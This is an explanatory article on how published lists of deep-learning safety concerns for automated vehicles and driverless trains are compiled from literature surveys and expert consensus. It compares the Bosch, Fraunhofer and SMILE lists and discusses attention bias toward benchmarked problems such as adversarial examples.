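# How lists of deep-learning safety concerns are derived from literature surveys and expert consensus

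## What a list of deep-learning safety concerns is, and two ways to make one

A list of deep-learning safety concerns is a published set of known reasons why a deep neural network can give unsafe output, or why engineers cannot show that the network is safe. Companies that build automated cars and driverless trains work through such lists when they argue that a vehicle is fit for the road or the track. The lists are short, and three of the better documented ones have nine, ten and fourteen entries. The entries come from research papers, discussion among engineers, or both.

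The source of a list's entries matters because researchers study some problems more than others. Some problems have a benchmark, a shared dataset and score for comparing methods, which makes them easy to write papers about. Others, such as an ill-judged training objective or a badly worded labelling guideline, have no benchmark. A list compiled from papers might reflect this imbalance, while experts might correct it or have blind spots of their own.

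### Why ordinary software assurance does not fit a perception network

A deep neural network (DNN) is a chain of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the numbers it receives and passes the result on. A perception network in a vehicle takes a camera image and returns a description of the scene, such as boxes around pedestrians and cars or a label for every pixel (road, rail, sky). Other software uses that description to brake or steer.

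Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like. Engineers collect images xᵢ, pair them with the right answers yᵢ, and adjust the network's parameters θ to make the loss

L(θ) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

as small as they can, which means giving the right answers a high probability on the images they happen to have. A network trained this way picks up correlations between pixels and boxes and no causal or semantic relations, as Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, point out. They work at Bosch, the German car supplier, and theirs is the nine-entry list.

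Ordinary assurance starts from a specification and checks that the code meets it. Both steps are difficult with a perception network. Engineers cannot specify the pixels of every possible pedestrian, which is why they use a network. A trained network is also very unlike source code, so the usual practices, such as code inspection or a ban on risky programming constructs, do not carry over easily. Adler, Akram and colleagues (2019) make that point in *Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications* before looking for replacements.

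ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, deals with hazards that arise when a system departs from its specified behaviour. A network that misses a pedestrian in fog may not have departed from its specification, because the program ran as built. Brute-force testing does not solve this problem, because a statistically sound estimate of behaviour in an open environment would take an impractical number of test samples, according to *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024).

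A separate standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers this gap. It deals with systems that have limits even without a fault. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which are weaknesses that can lead a function to give a wrong output even when it works as built.

### From a concern to a hazard: one stop sign

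*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) adds safety concerns to the start of the standard's cause-and-effect model. This second Bosch paper contains the fourteen-entry list. Its example is a type of stop sign that the network never saw in training.

The safety concern is that the training data contained no signs like this one. As a result, the network does not generalise to such signs, which is a functional insufficiency. This weakness is present from the end of training but may cause no harm for years. The triggering condition occurs when the car encounters the sign. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), an analysis of the same model, also includes bad weather or an odd appearance in the triggering condition when they contribute to the miss. The network then gives a wrong output, reporting that there is no stop sign. If nothing else in the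 vehicle compensates for the error, the car drives through the junction without stopping, which is the hazardous behaviour.

A concern makes harm more likely but not certain, because the chain of events leading to harm can break at any step. If the network mistakes the new sign for another sign that also requires a stop, the output is wrong but the car still stops. A second sensor may also detect what the camera missed.

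A concern is defined by its underlying cause, rather than by the wrong output one can observe, because the same wrong output can have different causes. Abrecht and colleagues also describe a car that misses a familiar stop sign because the scene contains an adversarial patch, a pattern that an attacker has placed there. The car runs the junction in both cases, but adding photographs of rare signs to the training set would probably do little against the patch.

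The patch is one form of adversarial example, an input that someone alters on purpose to make the network get it wrong. Much of the research uses a stricter, pixel-level version. Given an image x, the attacker looks for an image x′ that the network gets wrong and that differs from x by no more than a small limit ε, so that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. Willers and colleagues think this version is probably negligible for vehicles, because the attacker would need access to the pixel data inside the car. They are more worried about stickers and patches, which only require access to the street.

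Brittleness is a broader term than "adversarial examples". A network is brittle if its output changes greatly when its input changes in ways that don't affect the meaning, such as through fog, sensor noise or deliberate attacks. Both Bosch lists have an entry for brittleness but no separate entry for adversarial examples, so counting headings would miss adversarial examples, which both lists discuss.

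The meaning of "safety concern" has shifted. Willers and colleagues defined it as an underlying issue that may negatively affect safety, either by causing a functional insufficiency or by making safety hard to assess. Abrecht and colleagues define it more narrowly, as the source of a functional insufficiency in the network. Their own list does not quite fit that definition, because it includes evaluation that ignores safety, which hides weaknesses in a network but does not cause them. The broader definition fits both lists better and covers problems with the network, its data and its evaluation.

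### What an entry on the list is for

Before a vehicle goes into service, its makers write a safety case (also called an assurance case), a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, most of them at Siemens, show how a list of concerns contributes to a safety case, using the example of a neural network that detects the track ahead of a driverless regional train. They break each concern into goals and turn each goal into a requirement that is either met or not met. They then measure and make repairs until the requirement is met.

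Take the concern "inaccurate data labels". One requirement is that a human inspector reviews more than x percent of the labels. Another has the engineers train the same network twice, once on accurate labels and once on labels with errors, and compare a performance score PI on one clean test set:

|PI(F_acc) − PI(F_inacc)| ≤ ε

F_acc and F_inacc are the two trained versions, and ε is a tolerance fixed beforehand. This takes a fair amount of work, which a team does because the concern is on a list. The method also helps the team find blind spots by showing which listed concerns have no measure against them yet, but it doesn't reveal concerns that nobody has listed.

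A concern left off the list may therefore never be examined. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, holds that risk management has to ensure that the risk sources it addresses are complete, and compares its own list to the preliminary hazard lists of classical safety engineering. An unlisted weakness can still come to light, because ISO 21448 requires makers to validate that the risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable and to monitor vehicles in the field. But Willers and colleagues concede that unknown problems turn up only "by chance", and in the field that can mean after an accident.

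An unnecessary entry does much less harm than a missing one. The train engineers considered adversarial attacks as part of robustness. In their risk analysis, they judged the likelihood of such an attack on the train to be negligible, and they doubted that hardening the network would help much. They reduced the requirement to a written argument, which a team with safety, AI and railway expertise has to approve. If lists drawn from papers are skewed, most of the harm should therefore come from what they leave out.

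### Two routes and four editorial acts

The first way to make a list is to survey published papers, and the standard method is the systematic mapping study. *Systematic Mapping Studies in Software Engineering* (Petersen, Feldt and colleagues, 2008) sets out the procedure for that field. Researchers define their research questions, search databases, screen the results, derive categories from the abstracts, then sort the papers into those categories and count them. Adler and colleagues followed this procedure and arrived at ten challenges, which they described as "repeatedly reported" in the literature.

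The second way to make a list is to seek agreement among experts. Abrecht and colleagues started from the earlier Bosch list and revised it in discussion with safety experts and engineers.

The two methods overlap. Adler's team asked senior experts for a first batch of papers and for keywords before it ran its search, so expert opinion shaped what the search could find. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues advise teams to start from the literature and then have AI specialists, domain experts and safety engineers filter the result. Experts also read papers, so it is hard to compare "literature lists" cleanly with "expert lists".

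Whatever the route, somebody has to edit, and there are four things an editor can do:

- **Adding.** Abrecht and colleagues put in an entry on decisions made while building the model, such as the choice of loss function, which the earlier list had treated as a black box.
- **Merging.** Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, collected 107 labels from four raters and reduced them to 40 risk sources, joining labels that meant the same thing in different words.
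- **Splitting.** One broad Bosch entry, on training data that poorly approximate the real world, became four.
- **Dropping.** A mapping study drops papers through its exclusion criteria, and a concern that appears only in those papers goes with them. A project team drops entries that do not apply, such as problems with synthetic data where it uses none.

An editor can also keep similar concerns separate. Abrecht and colleagues did this with two kinds of distribution shift, one where the world changes over time and one where the development data come from the wrong sensor or region. They grant that some remedies address both, but engineers cannot control how the world changes, and a single entry would hide that difference.

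These choices determine how many entries a topic gets, so a longer list is not necessarily broader. The 2026 list, for example, is derived from the European Union's AI Act, and five of its forty entries (data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial input, confidentiality attacks and exploitation of model flaws) come from a single passage on cybersecurity. Distribution shift has no entry because the articles the list's makers analysed do not explicitly address it. The makers explain step by step how they did their merging, which is unusual if lists of concerns resemble other classifications in software engineering. *Taxonomies in software engineering*, a review of 270 papers, found that authors usually neither describe nor justify their design decisions well.

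### The hypothesis, and what would count against it

People tend to use "publication bias" for any skew in the literature, which conflates two different things. Strictly, publication bias means that a study is more likely to be published when its result is positive or striking. If twenty teams test a method for detecting distribution shift, it works for five of them, and only those five publish, the method looks better than it is. Attention bias is the uneven number of studies per problem, and it affects which problems a reader of the literature comes across at all. If five hundred teams study adversarial examples, ten study labelling errors, and every team publishes, a reader is much less likely to come across labelling errors. The counts in a mapping study show which topics researchers have emphasised, but not which studies went unpublished.

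The hypothesis here concerns attention bias, and it has four steps:

1. A problem acquires a benchmark.
2. The benchmark draws papers, because a better score is a publishable result.
3. A survey meets the problem often, because papers are its raw material.
4. The problem gets an entry, while an equally serious one with few papers gets none, or only a share of a broader entry.

For adversarial examples, a cycle of defences and attacks also drives the second step. Willers and colleagues describe several defences that gave good results at first but were broken by new attacks soon after publication. Each round can produce one paper on the defence and another on the attack without adding a new safety concern.

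A toy calculation helps with the third step. Suppose a survey's search and screening have a 5 percent chance of catching each relevant paper, independently of the others. The probability of finding at least one of the n papers on a problem is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40 percent for ten papers and over 99 percent for a hundred. If the compilers require at least two papers, the figures are about 9 and 96 percent. The 5 percent is invented and real searches are not random draws, but in this model a problem with a thousand papers is hardly more likely to be found than one with a hundred. So the bias, if it exists, should show up mainly as missing entries for rarely studied problems, and perhaps as popular problems being split into more entries.

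Several findings would count against the hypothesis. If lists from surveys contain problems without benchmarks about as often as expert lists do, the third and fourth steps have little effect. If the number of papers on a problem does not predict whether it gets an entry, that would contradict the chain more directly. If engineers listed a concern before it had a benchmark, the benchmark cannot be why it was listed. And if project teams routinely give reasons for setting aside irrelevant entries, as the train engineers did, over-representation could be real but have little practical effect, though concerns that never got listed would still be missing.

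The hardest alternative to rule out is that adversarial examples have both a large literature and a place on the lists because they are important. Sources that do not depend on research papers, such as records of real failures or practitioners' accounts of problems in their own work, could help here. If those sources also put deliberate attacks near the top, the literature may be right. The SOTIF standard excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope, but this is only weak evidence that attacks reached the Bosch lists from research papers, because a network that a patch can fool is brittle whether or not anyone makes the patch. The list drawn from the EU AI Act is just as ambiguous. It includes adversarial input even though it is based on a legal text, which is either independent support for the entry or a sign that the law's drafters had read the same papers.

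## Lists built from literature surveys

A literature survey can list a problem only if papers about it get past the search and screening. Adler and colleagues, most of them at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software-engineering institute, published their search string and selection rules, along with their doubts about both, so readers can trace how they arrived at their ten challenges. They wanted to catalogue good engineering practice for neural networks in safety-critical uses, including driving, aviation and medicine.

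### How 885 papers became 43

The team revised its search string over thirteen rounds, sampling the results each time to see how many were irrelevant. In September 2018 it ran the final version on Scopus, an index of peer-reviewed publications. A paper matched if its title, abstract or keywords contained a term for neural networks or machine learning, a term for safety (such as "safety" or "mission critical"), and the word "challenge", "problem" or "risk". The team accepted only English journal and conference papers in computer science, for a total of 885.

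The safety word probably matters most for bias. A computer-vision paper that shows how altered pixels fool an image classifier, and measures the effect on a standard benchmark, does not match if its abstract never mentions safety. The search may therefore exclude much of the benchmark-driven literature before anyone reads a title. It also lets in papers that have little to do with perception. For example, the team's table of methods cites a network that predicts how far rock flies when miners blast it, and another that slows down a hoist.

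Five researchers tried out the selection rules together on the first 50 papers. Two people then judged each paper, mostly by its title, reading the abstract when the title left them unsure, and kept 185. Three researchers checked the full texts of these and kept 43. They included any paper that described methods for making networks safe or dealt directly with the difficulties. They included a paper that merely used a network in a safety-critical context only if a wrong output could put the system in a hazardous state that it could no longer control and the paper reported at least one problem with using the network.

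The condition about hazardous states excludes applications with a redundant safety channel, a separate path that keeps the system safe when the network fails. Adler and colleagues reasoned that network failures are not safety-critical in such a design. But the people who build these designs are the ones likely to discover that the fallback takes over too late, or that fog makes both channels fail. Some of this experience still entered the survey through papers about methods, since the final table of methods includes a "safety bag", a second channel that works without machine learning.

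Adler and colleagues included only papers that reported problems, so their list can hold only problems that some researcher had already recognised. If a team trains a pedestrian detector on badly labelled images and never notices, it reports no problem and its paper drops out. Adler and colleagues did not expect to learn anything from such authors, which is reasonable if the aim is to collect stated problems. They express confidence in the list's completeness only for challenges "currently within the scope of researchers".

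They also lost 28 of the 185 papers (15 percent) because they could not get the full text. Of the 157 papers they could read, 43 passed, so at the same rate the missing ones would have added about eight more. Eight more papers would hardly change the standing of a frequently discussed problem, but they could determine whether a rare one appears at all.

The team also acknowledges that relying on senior experts for keywords may have biased the search, and that it searched only Scopus, against the advice of the guidelines it was following. Its reason was that earlier studies had found a large overlap between databases.

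### The ten challenges and their counts

Four researchers divided the 43 papers among themselves and tagged the passages that described a challenge or a method. Only one researcher read each paper, so any passage that person missed was left out. The group then sorted the tags into clusters. For each type of tag, the person with the most clusters presented them, the others proposed changes, and senior experts checked that the result was plausible. This produced ten challenges and 54 methods for dealing with them.

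| Challenge | Methods that the papers link to it | Including links the team added |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | 19 | 23 |
| Training data distributed like the operating conditions | 8 | 8 |
| Assurance of safety-related properties | 8 | 9 |
| Runtime safety | 8 | 9 |
| Noisy real-world data | 7 | 7 |
| Generalisation | 5 | 8 |
| Interpretability | 4 | 5 |
| Development process for networks | 4 | 6 |
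| Convergence of training | 1 | 2 |
| Robustness against adversarial attacks | 1 | 2 |

These figures count methods, not papers. Nineteen of the 54 methods help with verification and validation, according to the papers, and one method can help with several challenges. Adler and colleagues do not say how many papers mention each challenge or how many mentions a challenge needed to count as "repeatedly reported".

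Several of the ten, such as "runtime safety" and "verification and validation", describe an engineering task rather than a reason why a network fails. The surveyed papers may be the reason. The team had also tagged the properties of networks that give rise to the challenges, such as training that does not produce the same result twice, but gave up on analysing them because the papers rarely mentioned them. A safety concern in the Bosch sense is such an underlying cause, so the literature lacked part of what a safety engineer would want from the survey.

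Adversarial attacks tie for last in the table. The papers link one method to them, calculating how much disturbance a network can tolerate, and the team added another, training on slightly disturbed images. Adler and colleagues note that researchers had not yet studied such attacks much in safety-critical systems. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the attention-bias hypothesis, because adversarial examples got their own entry even though the safety literature of 2018 had few methods for them. The hypothesis could still hold if safety researchers brought up attacks because the rest of machine learning was discussing them. Counting how many of the 43 papers mention attacks, and checking whom those papers cite on the subject, would help settle this.

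### What a repetition rule would do

Suppose that "repeatedly reported" means reported in at least two of the 43 papers. This threshold is an assumption, chosen because two is the smallest number that counts as repetition. Let p be the share of papers in the relevant literature that report a given problem, and treat the 43 papers as independent draws from that literature. The number of papers that report the problem then follows a binomial distribution, and the probability that the problem gets listed is

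P(listed) = 1 − (1 − p)⁴³ − 43p(1 − p)⁴²

The formula calculates the probability that at least two papers report the problem by subtracting from 1 the probability that none does and the probability that exactly one does. The table also gives results for a looser and a stricter rule.

| Share of the literature that reports the problem | Listed if one paper is enough | Listed if two are needed | Listed if three are needed |
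|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10% | 99% | 94% | 82% |
| 5% | 89% | 64% | 36% |
| 2% | 58% | 21% | 5% |
| 1% | 35% | 7% | 1% |

A problem reported in a fifth of the papers will almost certainly make the list under any of these rules. A problem reported in 2 percent of them has a 21 percent chance if the rule requires two papers, and the survey would have to cover about 236 papers to raise that chance to 95 percent. The formula does not account for how dangerous a problem is.

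Popular topics can also crowd out rare ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 papers report labelling errors, and researchers then publish another 1,000 papers on adversarial attacks, none of which mentions labels. The share of papers reporting labelling errors falls from 2 to 1 percent, and the chance that a survey of 43 papers lists these errors falls from 21 to 7 percent. Reading every paper avoids this but takes time, and Adler and colleagues restricted their search partly to limit the work.

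Merging problems, by contrast, makes them more likely to be listed. If an editor puts five unrelated problems that each appear in 2 percent of papers under one heading, roughly 10 percent of papers report at least one of them, and the heading has a 93 percent chance of being listed. So under a repetition rule, a rare problem may lose its own entry but still be covered by a broader one. In the survey by Adler and colleagues, the entry on noisy real-world data covers noise both in training data and during operation. Labelling errors could fit there too, though an engineer working through the list might not think of them.

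Real papers are not independent draws, because research groups cite one another and repeat the same introductions. A rare problem that one laboratory cares about can easily appear in two papers while an equally rare one appears in none. The percentages are therefore a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

### The SMILE study

*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reports on SMILE, a Swedish project that brought together the research institute RISE, the truck maker Volvo AB, Volvo Cars and two engineering firms. The project held six workshops with the industrial partners, reviewed the literature on checking safety-critical systems that use machine learning, and surveyed practitioners about the results.

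The researchers found papers for the review by snowballing instead of using a search string. They picked 14 papers from exploratory Google Scholar searches, then checked those papers' reference lists (backward snowballing) and looked up later papers that cited them (forward snowballing). They repeated this with each new batch. Over four rounds they added 13, 18, 13 and 6 papers, bringing the total to 64. Four works seem to appear twice in the published table under different labels, so the true number may be closer to 60.

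Snowballing suits a young field without settled terms, because it can find papers whatever words they use. However, its results depend on the starting papers. The researchers included a 2003 overview of neural-network research for NASA specifically to reach work from the early 2000s, and 29 of the 64 papers date from 2002 to 2007, when the main subject was flight controllers that adapt during flight. None of the 14 starting papers is mainly about adversarial attacks. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019), the journal version of the study, again calls the choice of starting papers a major threat to validity and warns that snowballing can miss groups who mostly cite each other.

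The inclusion rules also shaped the result. A paper had to deal with verification, validation or safety analysis, and the researchers excluded papers aimed at other engineering questions, such as requirements or software architecture. They later report that none of the solutions in the papers they included addresses requirements specification or systems engineering, and they interpret this as a research gap. Their exclusion rule may account for some of that gap.

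The researchers then sorted the challenges and solutions they found in the papers. For the challenges, they first tried the five problems in a well-known Google Brain paper on AI safety, which include safe exploration and reward hacking (a system scoring well without doing what its designers wanted). For the solutions, they tried four general safety strategies from Kush Varshney's work, such as keeping a system safe even when it fails. Neither scheme covered the material, so they built new categories from the papers themselves, including seven kinds of challenge.

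| Challenge category | Distinct challenges in the papers | Papers that report them | Practitioners' rating, median and most common (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-space explosion (too many possible inputs to test) | 6 | 4 | 4 and 5 |
| Robustness | 4 | 4 | 5 and 5 |
| Test specification | 3 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| Requirements specification | 3 | 2 | 4 and 5 |
| Systems engineering | 2 | 2 | 4 and 5 |
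| Transparency | 2 | 2 | 4 and 5 |
| Adversarial attacks | 1 | 1 | 4 and 4 |

All seven categories in this table come from only eight of the 64 papers. Many of those eight report challenges in several categories, and a 2004 NASA report on adaptive neural networks contributes to five.

The adversarial attacks category comes from a single paper, by Sanjit Seshia and co-workers, on formally verifying AI systems. It is the only category that a two-paper minimum would have removed. Borg and colleagues could also easily have merged it into robustness, which they define as operation with invalid inputs or in stressful conditions, since an altered image could count as an invalid input. The number of papers in the sample cannot explain why they gave attacks a separate heading, but the fame of adversarial examples outside the sample might.

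Training data, however, have no category. According to Borg and colleagues' summary, Seshia's group names the systematic generation of training and test data as one of five main challenges. Adler and colleagues have two entries on data. The two reviews draw on some of the same literature, including the NASA overview of 2003, so the difference probably comes partly from how each team grouped its material, as well as from which papers it found.

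### What the literature, the workshops and the survey put forward

Three themes emerged from the workshops: the robustness of networks, how networks work with conventional software, and how to verify and validate them. Much of the discussion of robustness was about a camera that detects animals on the road. Participants wanted it to keep working at dusk, in rain and in sun glare. They worried about false alarms as well as misses, because a car that brakes for an animal that isn't there may be hit from behind. They agreed that no network can be robust without carefully chosen training data, and asked whether images taken from the height of a car are useful for a truck.

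The experts discussed data at length, although the project's literature review has no heading for it. Their discussion of robustness was mostly about weather and cameras. Attacks did not become a theme, but adversarial examples appear in the workshop account in a remark that simulation might help measure how sensitive a network is to them.

The workshops were not independent of the review, however. Discussions at the start of the project supplied search terms for finding the starting papers, and the researchers presented interim findings from the literature at the fourth workshop and final ones at the sixth. They also "repeatedly reminded the participants" to think about the whole system, not just the network. The theme of networks and conventional software may reflect those reminders as much as the participants' own priorities.

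Forty-nine practitioners answered the survey in July and August 2017, including 20 from the automotive industry and 14 from aerospace. The project recruited them through its own contacts and LinkedIn groups. The practitioners considered every category important. Robustness was rated highest, with 29 of the 42 people who rated it calling it extremely important. Adversarial attacks were the only category whose most common rating was below the maximum, though Borg and colleagues describe the difference as minor.

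None of the 49 respondents described themselves as an expert in machine learning, and eight had no knowledge of it. Those who knew more tended to give higher ratings to transparency (a rank correlation of 0.61) and state-space explosion (0.54). A low rating can therefore mean either that a problem is minor or that the respondent does not know it well. Eleven respondents gave no rating for adversarial attacks.

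The survey's main limitation is that practitioners could rate only the seven categories that the researchers had taken from the literature, so they could not give training data a high rating. They could add missing points only in free-text answers, where a few named the uncertainty of sensor data and the gap in knowledge between industry and regulators. A survey built this way can show that practitioners care less about a listed problem than researchers do, but it is much worse at finding problems that the literature has missed.

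Borg and colleagues conclude that industry stresses robustness while academia more often addresses state-space explosion and transparency. The finding on state-space explosion rests on six challenges against four, from four papers each, and another choice of starting papers could reverse it. The finding on transparency rests on a count of solutions, which address transparency more often than any other challenge even though only two papers report it as one. A survey that counted solutions would therefore rank the problems differently from one that counted reported challenges.

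The three sources agree fairly well on adversarial attacks. Attacks have the fewest papers, did not become a workshop theme, and got slightly lower ratings than the rest. This is weak evidence against the idea that the safety literature exaggerates them, and it comes from a small, mostly European group at a time when few of them knew much about machine learning. Both reviews also list problems with no obvious benchmark, such as the development process or requirements specification, which the hypothesis would not predict. But these headings are very broad, and none of them lists a specific problem such as a badly worded labelling guideline.

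### Reviews of 2025 and 2026

More recent reviews use different filters, though most cover neighbouring subjects and do not aim to list the weaknesses of perception networks. The closest, *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025), searched six databases plus outside sources such as patents and theses, and reduced 1,014 results to 51 papers. It also searched the preprint server arXiv but later removed preprints that had not been peer reviewed, which reduced the effect of the wider search.

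Patel and colleagues searched for papers containing the name or number of the SOTIF standard, which is a much narrower criterion than the word "safety". The search finds a paper on labelling errors or adversarial examples only if it mentions the standard. This should make the results depend less on benchmarks and more on what people who follow the standard write about. At a late stage that cut 96 papers to 51, they also removed papers that they considered redundant or of limited value. This makes the review tidier, but it removes the repetition needed to support a claim that a concern is "repeatedly reported".

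Other teams combine database searches with snowballing. For *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), the researchers searched four digital libraries, which returned 1,235 papers, and separately snowballed from nine starting papers, which gave 807. They kept 112 studies. Using both methods makes the results less dependent on any one search string or set of starting papers. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) also includes grey literature, meaning material published outside academic journals and conferences. The first search returned 7,186 items, and the researchers selected 60 and snowballed from those. Practitioners' problems are more likely to appear in such a collection. However, one exclusion rule removes grey literature whose terms restrict research use or comparisons between competitors without permission, which could exclude some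 companies' accounts of their own products.

Like the Swedish project, *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) combines literature reviews with a survey, but with 100 practitioners and researchers instead of 49. Professionals discussed the survey's design beforehand, and open-ended questions followed the survey, which gives people more room to raise issues missing from the literature. *The DevSafeOps Dilemma* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) examines how to update driving software quickly and keep it safe. It lists challenges in developing and operating such software, which a search for failures of perception networks could easily miss.

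A single passage can also be enough to put an item on a list, as it was when Schnitzer and colleagues derived their risk sources from the EU AI Act. They split the articles on high-risk systems into 111 candidate requirements and removed 24 under four stated rules, for example because a sentence gave permission but imposed no duty. The four raters practised on 21 until their agreement passed a set threshold, then classified all 87 remaining requirements. Two researchers did the merging independently and then compared results. Another team could repeat the extraction and get the same 87 requirements, which can't be guaranteed with a snowballing review.

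Some papers adopt an existing list instead of searching the literature. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) notes that the field has no common taxonomy and takes five limitations from earlier work by Sämann and co-workers: lack of generalisation, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness. Anything missing from the earlier list is therefore missing from this one too. Entries can also become narrower in use. The paper first describes lack of robustness as poor performance when the input is disturbed, with adversarial attacks as a particular case. When it later works out a hazard for each limitation, the one for robustness is an error caused by "crafted adversarial inputs", and the safety goal is to withstand manipulation. Unfamiliar driving conditions come under generalisation, but ordinary sensor noise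 has no hazard of its own. The list still has five entries, but adversarial examples have taken the place of the broader robustness entry. Pavlitska and colleagues' interest in security as well as safety may explain this choice.

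## Lists built by company experts, consortia and standards committees

Engineers who write a list from their own knowledge leave less evidence of how they made it than a literature survey, which records its search strings and exclusion rules. Readers have only the engineers' names, the colleagues they thank and, if they revise the list, the differences between the two versions. The nine Bosch concerns of 2020 are a good example because Bosch staff revised them four years later, a publicly funded consortium organised its safety work around them, and Siemens started its own lists from them.

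### Nine concerns from four authors

Willers and three colleagues, all in Bosch's automated-driving department, finished their list in January 2020. They thought most earlier papers dealt with safety too generally, and they wanted to describe the problems "on a deeply technical level". They mention no search for papers, no rule for including a concern and no panel of experts. They most likely wrote down problems they had met in their work or read about.

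They knew about the alternative. They discuss the survey by Adler and colleagues as related work and remark that the validity of its list of challenges "remains to be shown". That is fair, but their own paper doesn't show that the nine concerns are valid either.

The Bosch list was partly a consortium product from the start. The German economics ministry paid for part of the research through a project called KI Absicherung (roughly, "safeguarding AI"). The preprint's acknowledgements thank Peter Schlicht and Christian Hellert for reviewing the work, along with the rest of the project's consortium, and the published version adds Matthias Woehrle as a reviewer. The paper does not record what the reviewers criticised or what changed as a result.

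### From nine entries to fourteen

Two of the original authors, Stephanie Abrecht and Shervin Raafatnia, wrote the 2024 revision with Woehrle and Alexander Hirsch. They match every old entry with its successors, which makes the edits easy to follow.

| Entry in 2020 | Entry or entries in 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional shift over time | Distributional shift over time | Kept |
| Incomprehensible behaviour | Incomprehensibility | Kept |
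| Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | Unknown predictions for rare cases in the long tail | Kept |
| Brittleness | Brittleness | Kept |
| Inadequate separation of test and training data | Leakage in the development cycle | Kept |
| Dependence on labelling quality | Insufficient labelling quality | Kept |
| Data distribution is not a good approximation of the real world | Limited specifiability of the operational design domain; insufficient coverage of that domain; susceptibility to data biases; domain mismatch | Extended into four |
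| Unreliable confidence information | Uncertainty quantification challenges | Extended |
| Insufficient consideration of safety in metrics | Safety-agnostic performance evaluation | Extended |
| (none) | Idiosyncrasies of the model building process | New |
| (none) | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | New |

They kept six entries, but not all with the same content, and comparing the headings alone would not reveal every change. The 2024 entry on brittleness, for instance, also covers flicker, where a network detects an object in one video frame and loses it in the next. Willers and colleagues had discussed errors over consecutive frames only in their advice on metrics.

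The biggest change was to the entry on development data. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. Four problems with representing it now have their own entries:

- Engineers can describe the domain in words but not down to the level of pixels.
- A finite set of recordings misses some of the rare events in the domain.
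- People introduce biases when they choose where to record, or when they add extra examples of rare cases, which may make the network worse at other cases.
- Synthetic images, or recordings from a different camera, may not match what the vehicle will see.

The single entry of 2020 had already mentioned most of this, including biased collection and cameras mounted at varying angles, so the split added few new problems. But a team working through the list now has to address each one separately. The split also fits the revision's new grouping of concerns by whether they originate in the open world, the data, the network, or its analysis and evaluation. The first two of the four problems above fall under the open world, and the other two under data. Abrecht and colleagues hope that this grouping will help the right team in a company take charge of each concern.

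The extended entry on confidence used to be mostly about overconfident networks. It now separates kinds of uncertainty that need different methods, such as noise in the data and gaps in what the model has learned. It also warns that some uncertainty may be impossible to quantify.

The entry on metrics changed more subtly. Willers and colleagues worried that ordinary scores make a network look less safe than it is. In their example, missing a pedestrian 500 metres away from a car driving at 30 km/h lowers the score as much as missing someone directly in front of it. Abrecht and colleagues kept this point but added that scores can also make a network look safer than it is, because a test set full of large, clearly visible objects can hide failures on difficult ones.

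One of the two new entries, on model building, examines training, which was previously treated as a black box. It also covers the side effects of fixing a network's weaknesses. For example, adversarial training, which trains a network on altered images to make it less brittle, can lower its performance on ordinary images or make it less robust to other disturbances.

The entry on misalignment covers gaps between what engineers want, what they specify and what the trained network does. For instance, two networks can score equally well on their respective loss functions and still fail in entirely different situations. Abrecht and colleagues acknowledge the objection that intentions and requirements belong to systems engineering and so fall outside a list about neural networks. They include the entry anyway, because training creates a network's behaviour only implicitly and because they want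 systems, safety and machine-learning engineers to talk to each other. They also cite several recent papers that stress alignment, so research papers influenced this list too, even though they attribute the changes to feedback from engineers.

### When to split and when to merge

Abrecht and colleagues accept overlap between entries because one remedy can then address several concerns. They prefer to list problems with different causes separately, as they do with the two kinds of distributional shift.

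*Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) lists lack of efficiency as one of five weaknesses. HAD stands for highly automated driving. Pavlitska and colleagues later adopted this list. A network lacks efficiency if it takes too long to process an image or needs too much computation or memory. Because cars have limited hardware, an inefficient network can restrict the use of redundancy, such as a backup network.

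Abrecht and colleagues discuss this entry but decide against a separate one in their own list. They reason that a late prediction can cause the same problems as a false one, so a proper safety evaluation has to measure the time a network needs along with its other properties. They also say that their list covers underlying sources, while Sämann and colleagues list properties that networks lack.

This position is reasonable, but it is not entirely consistent with how they treated distributional shift. A better evaluation would reveal that a network is slow but not why, and a hardware shortage that rules out a backup is not an evaluation problem. Hardware limits are not among the fourteen headings.

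All nine original concerns survived the revision in some form. The first list may have been sound, or experts who start from a published list may find it easier to add entries than to remove them. A record of rejected candidates and objections would help to tell these explanations apart, but Abrecht and colleagues give none. They also do not say how many experts they consulted or how they gathered and weighed the feedback.

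### The KI Absicherung consortium

Hüger (2021) presented the project at a conference in *Towards Safe AI for Automated Driving*. The project began in July 2019 and was set to last three years. Its 24 partners included car makers, suppliers, research institutes and universities. Volkswagen led it, with Fraunhofer IAIS, a research institute for data analysis and AI, as co-leader. The ministry provided 19.2 million of the 41 million euro budget. The partners worked on a single function, detecting pedestrians.

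Hüger's definition of a safety concern is almost the same as the Bosch paper's. He names three sources for the project's concerns: the Bosch list, the list he had written with Sämann and Schlicht, and a paper by Schwalbe, Knie and others, including Sämann, on how to structure a safety argument.

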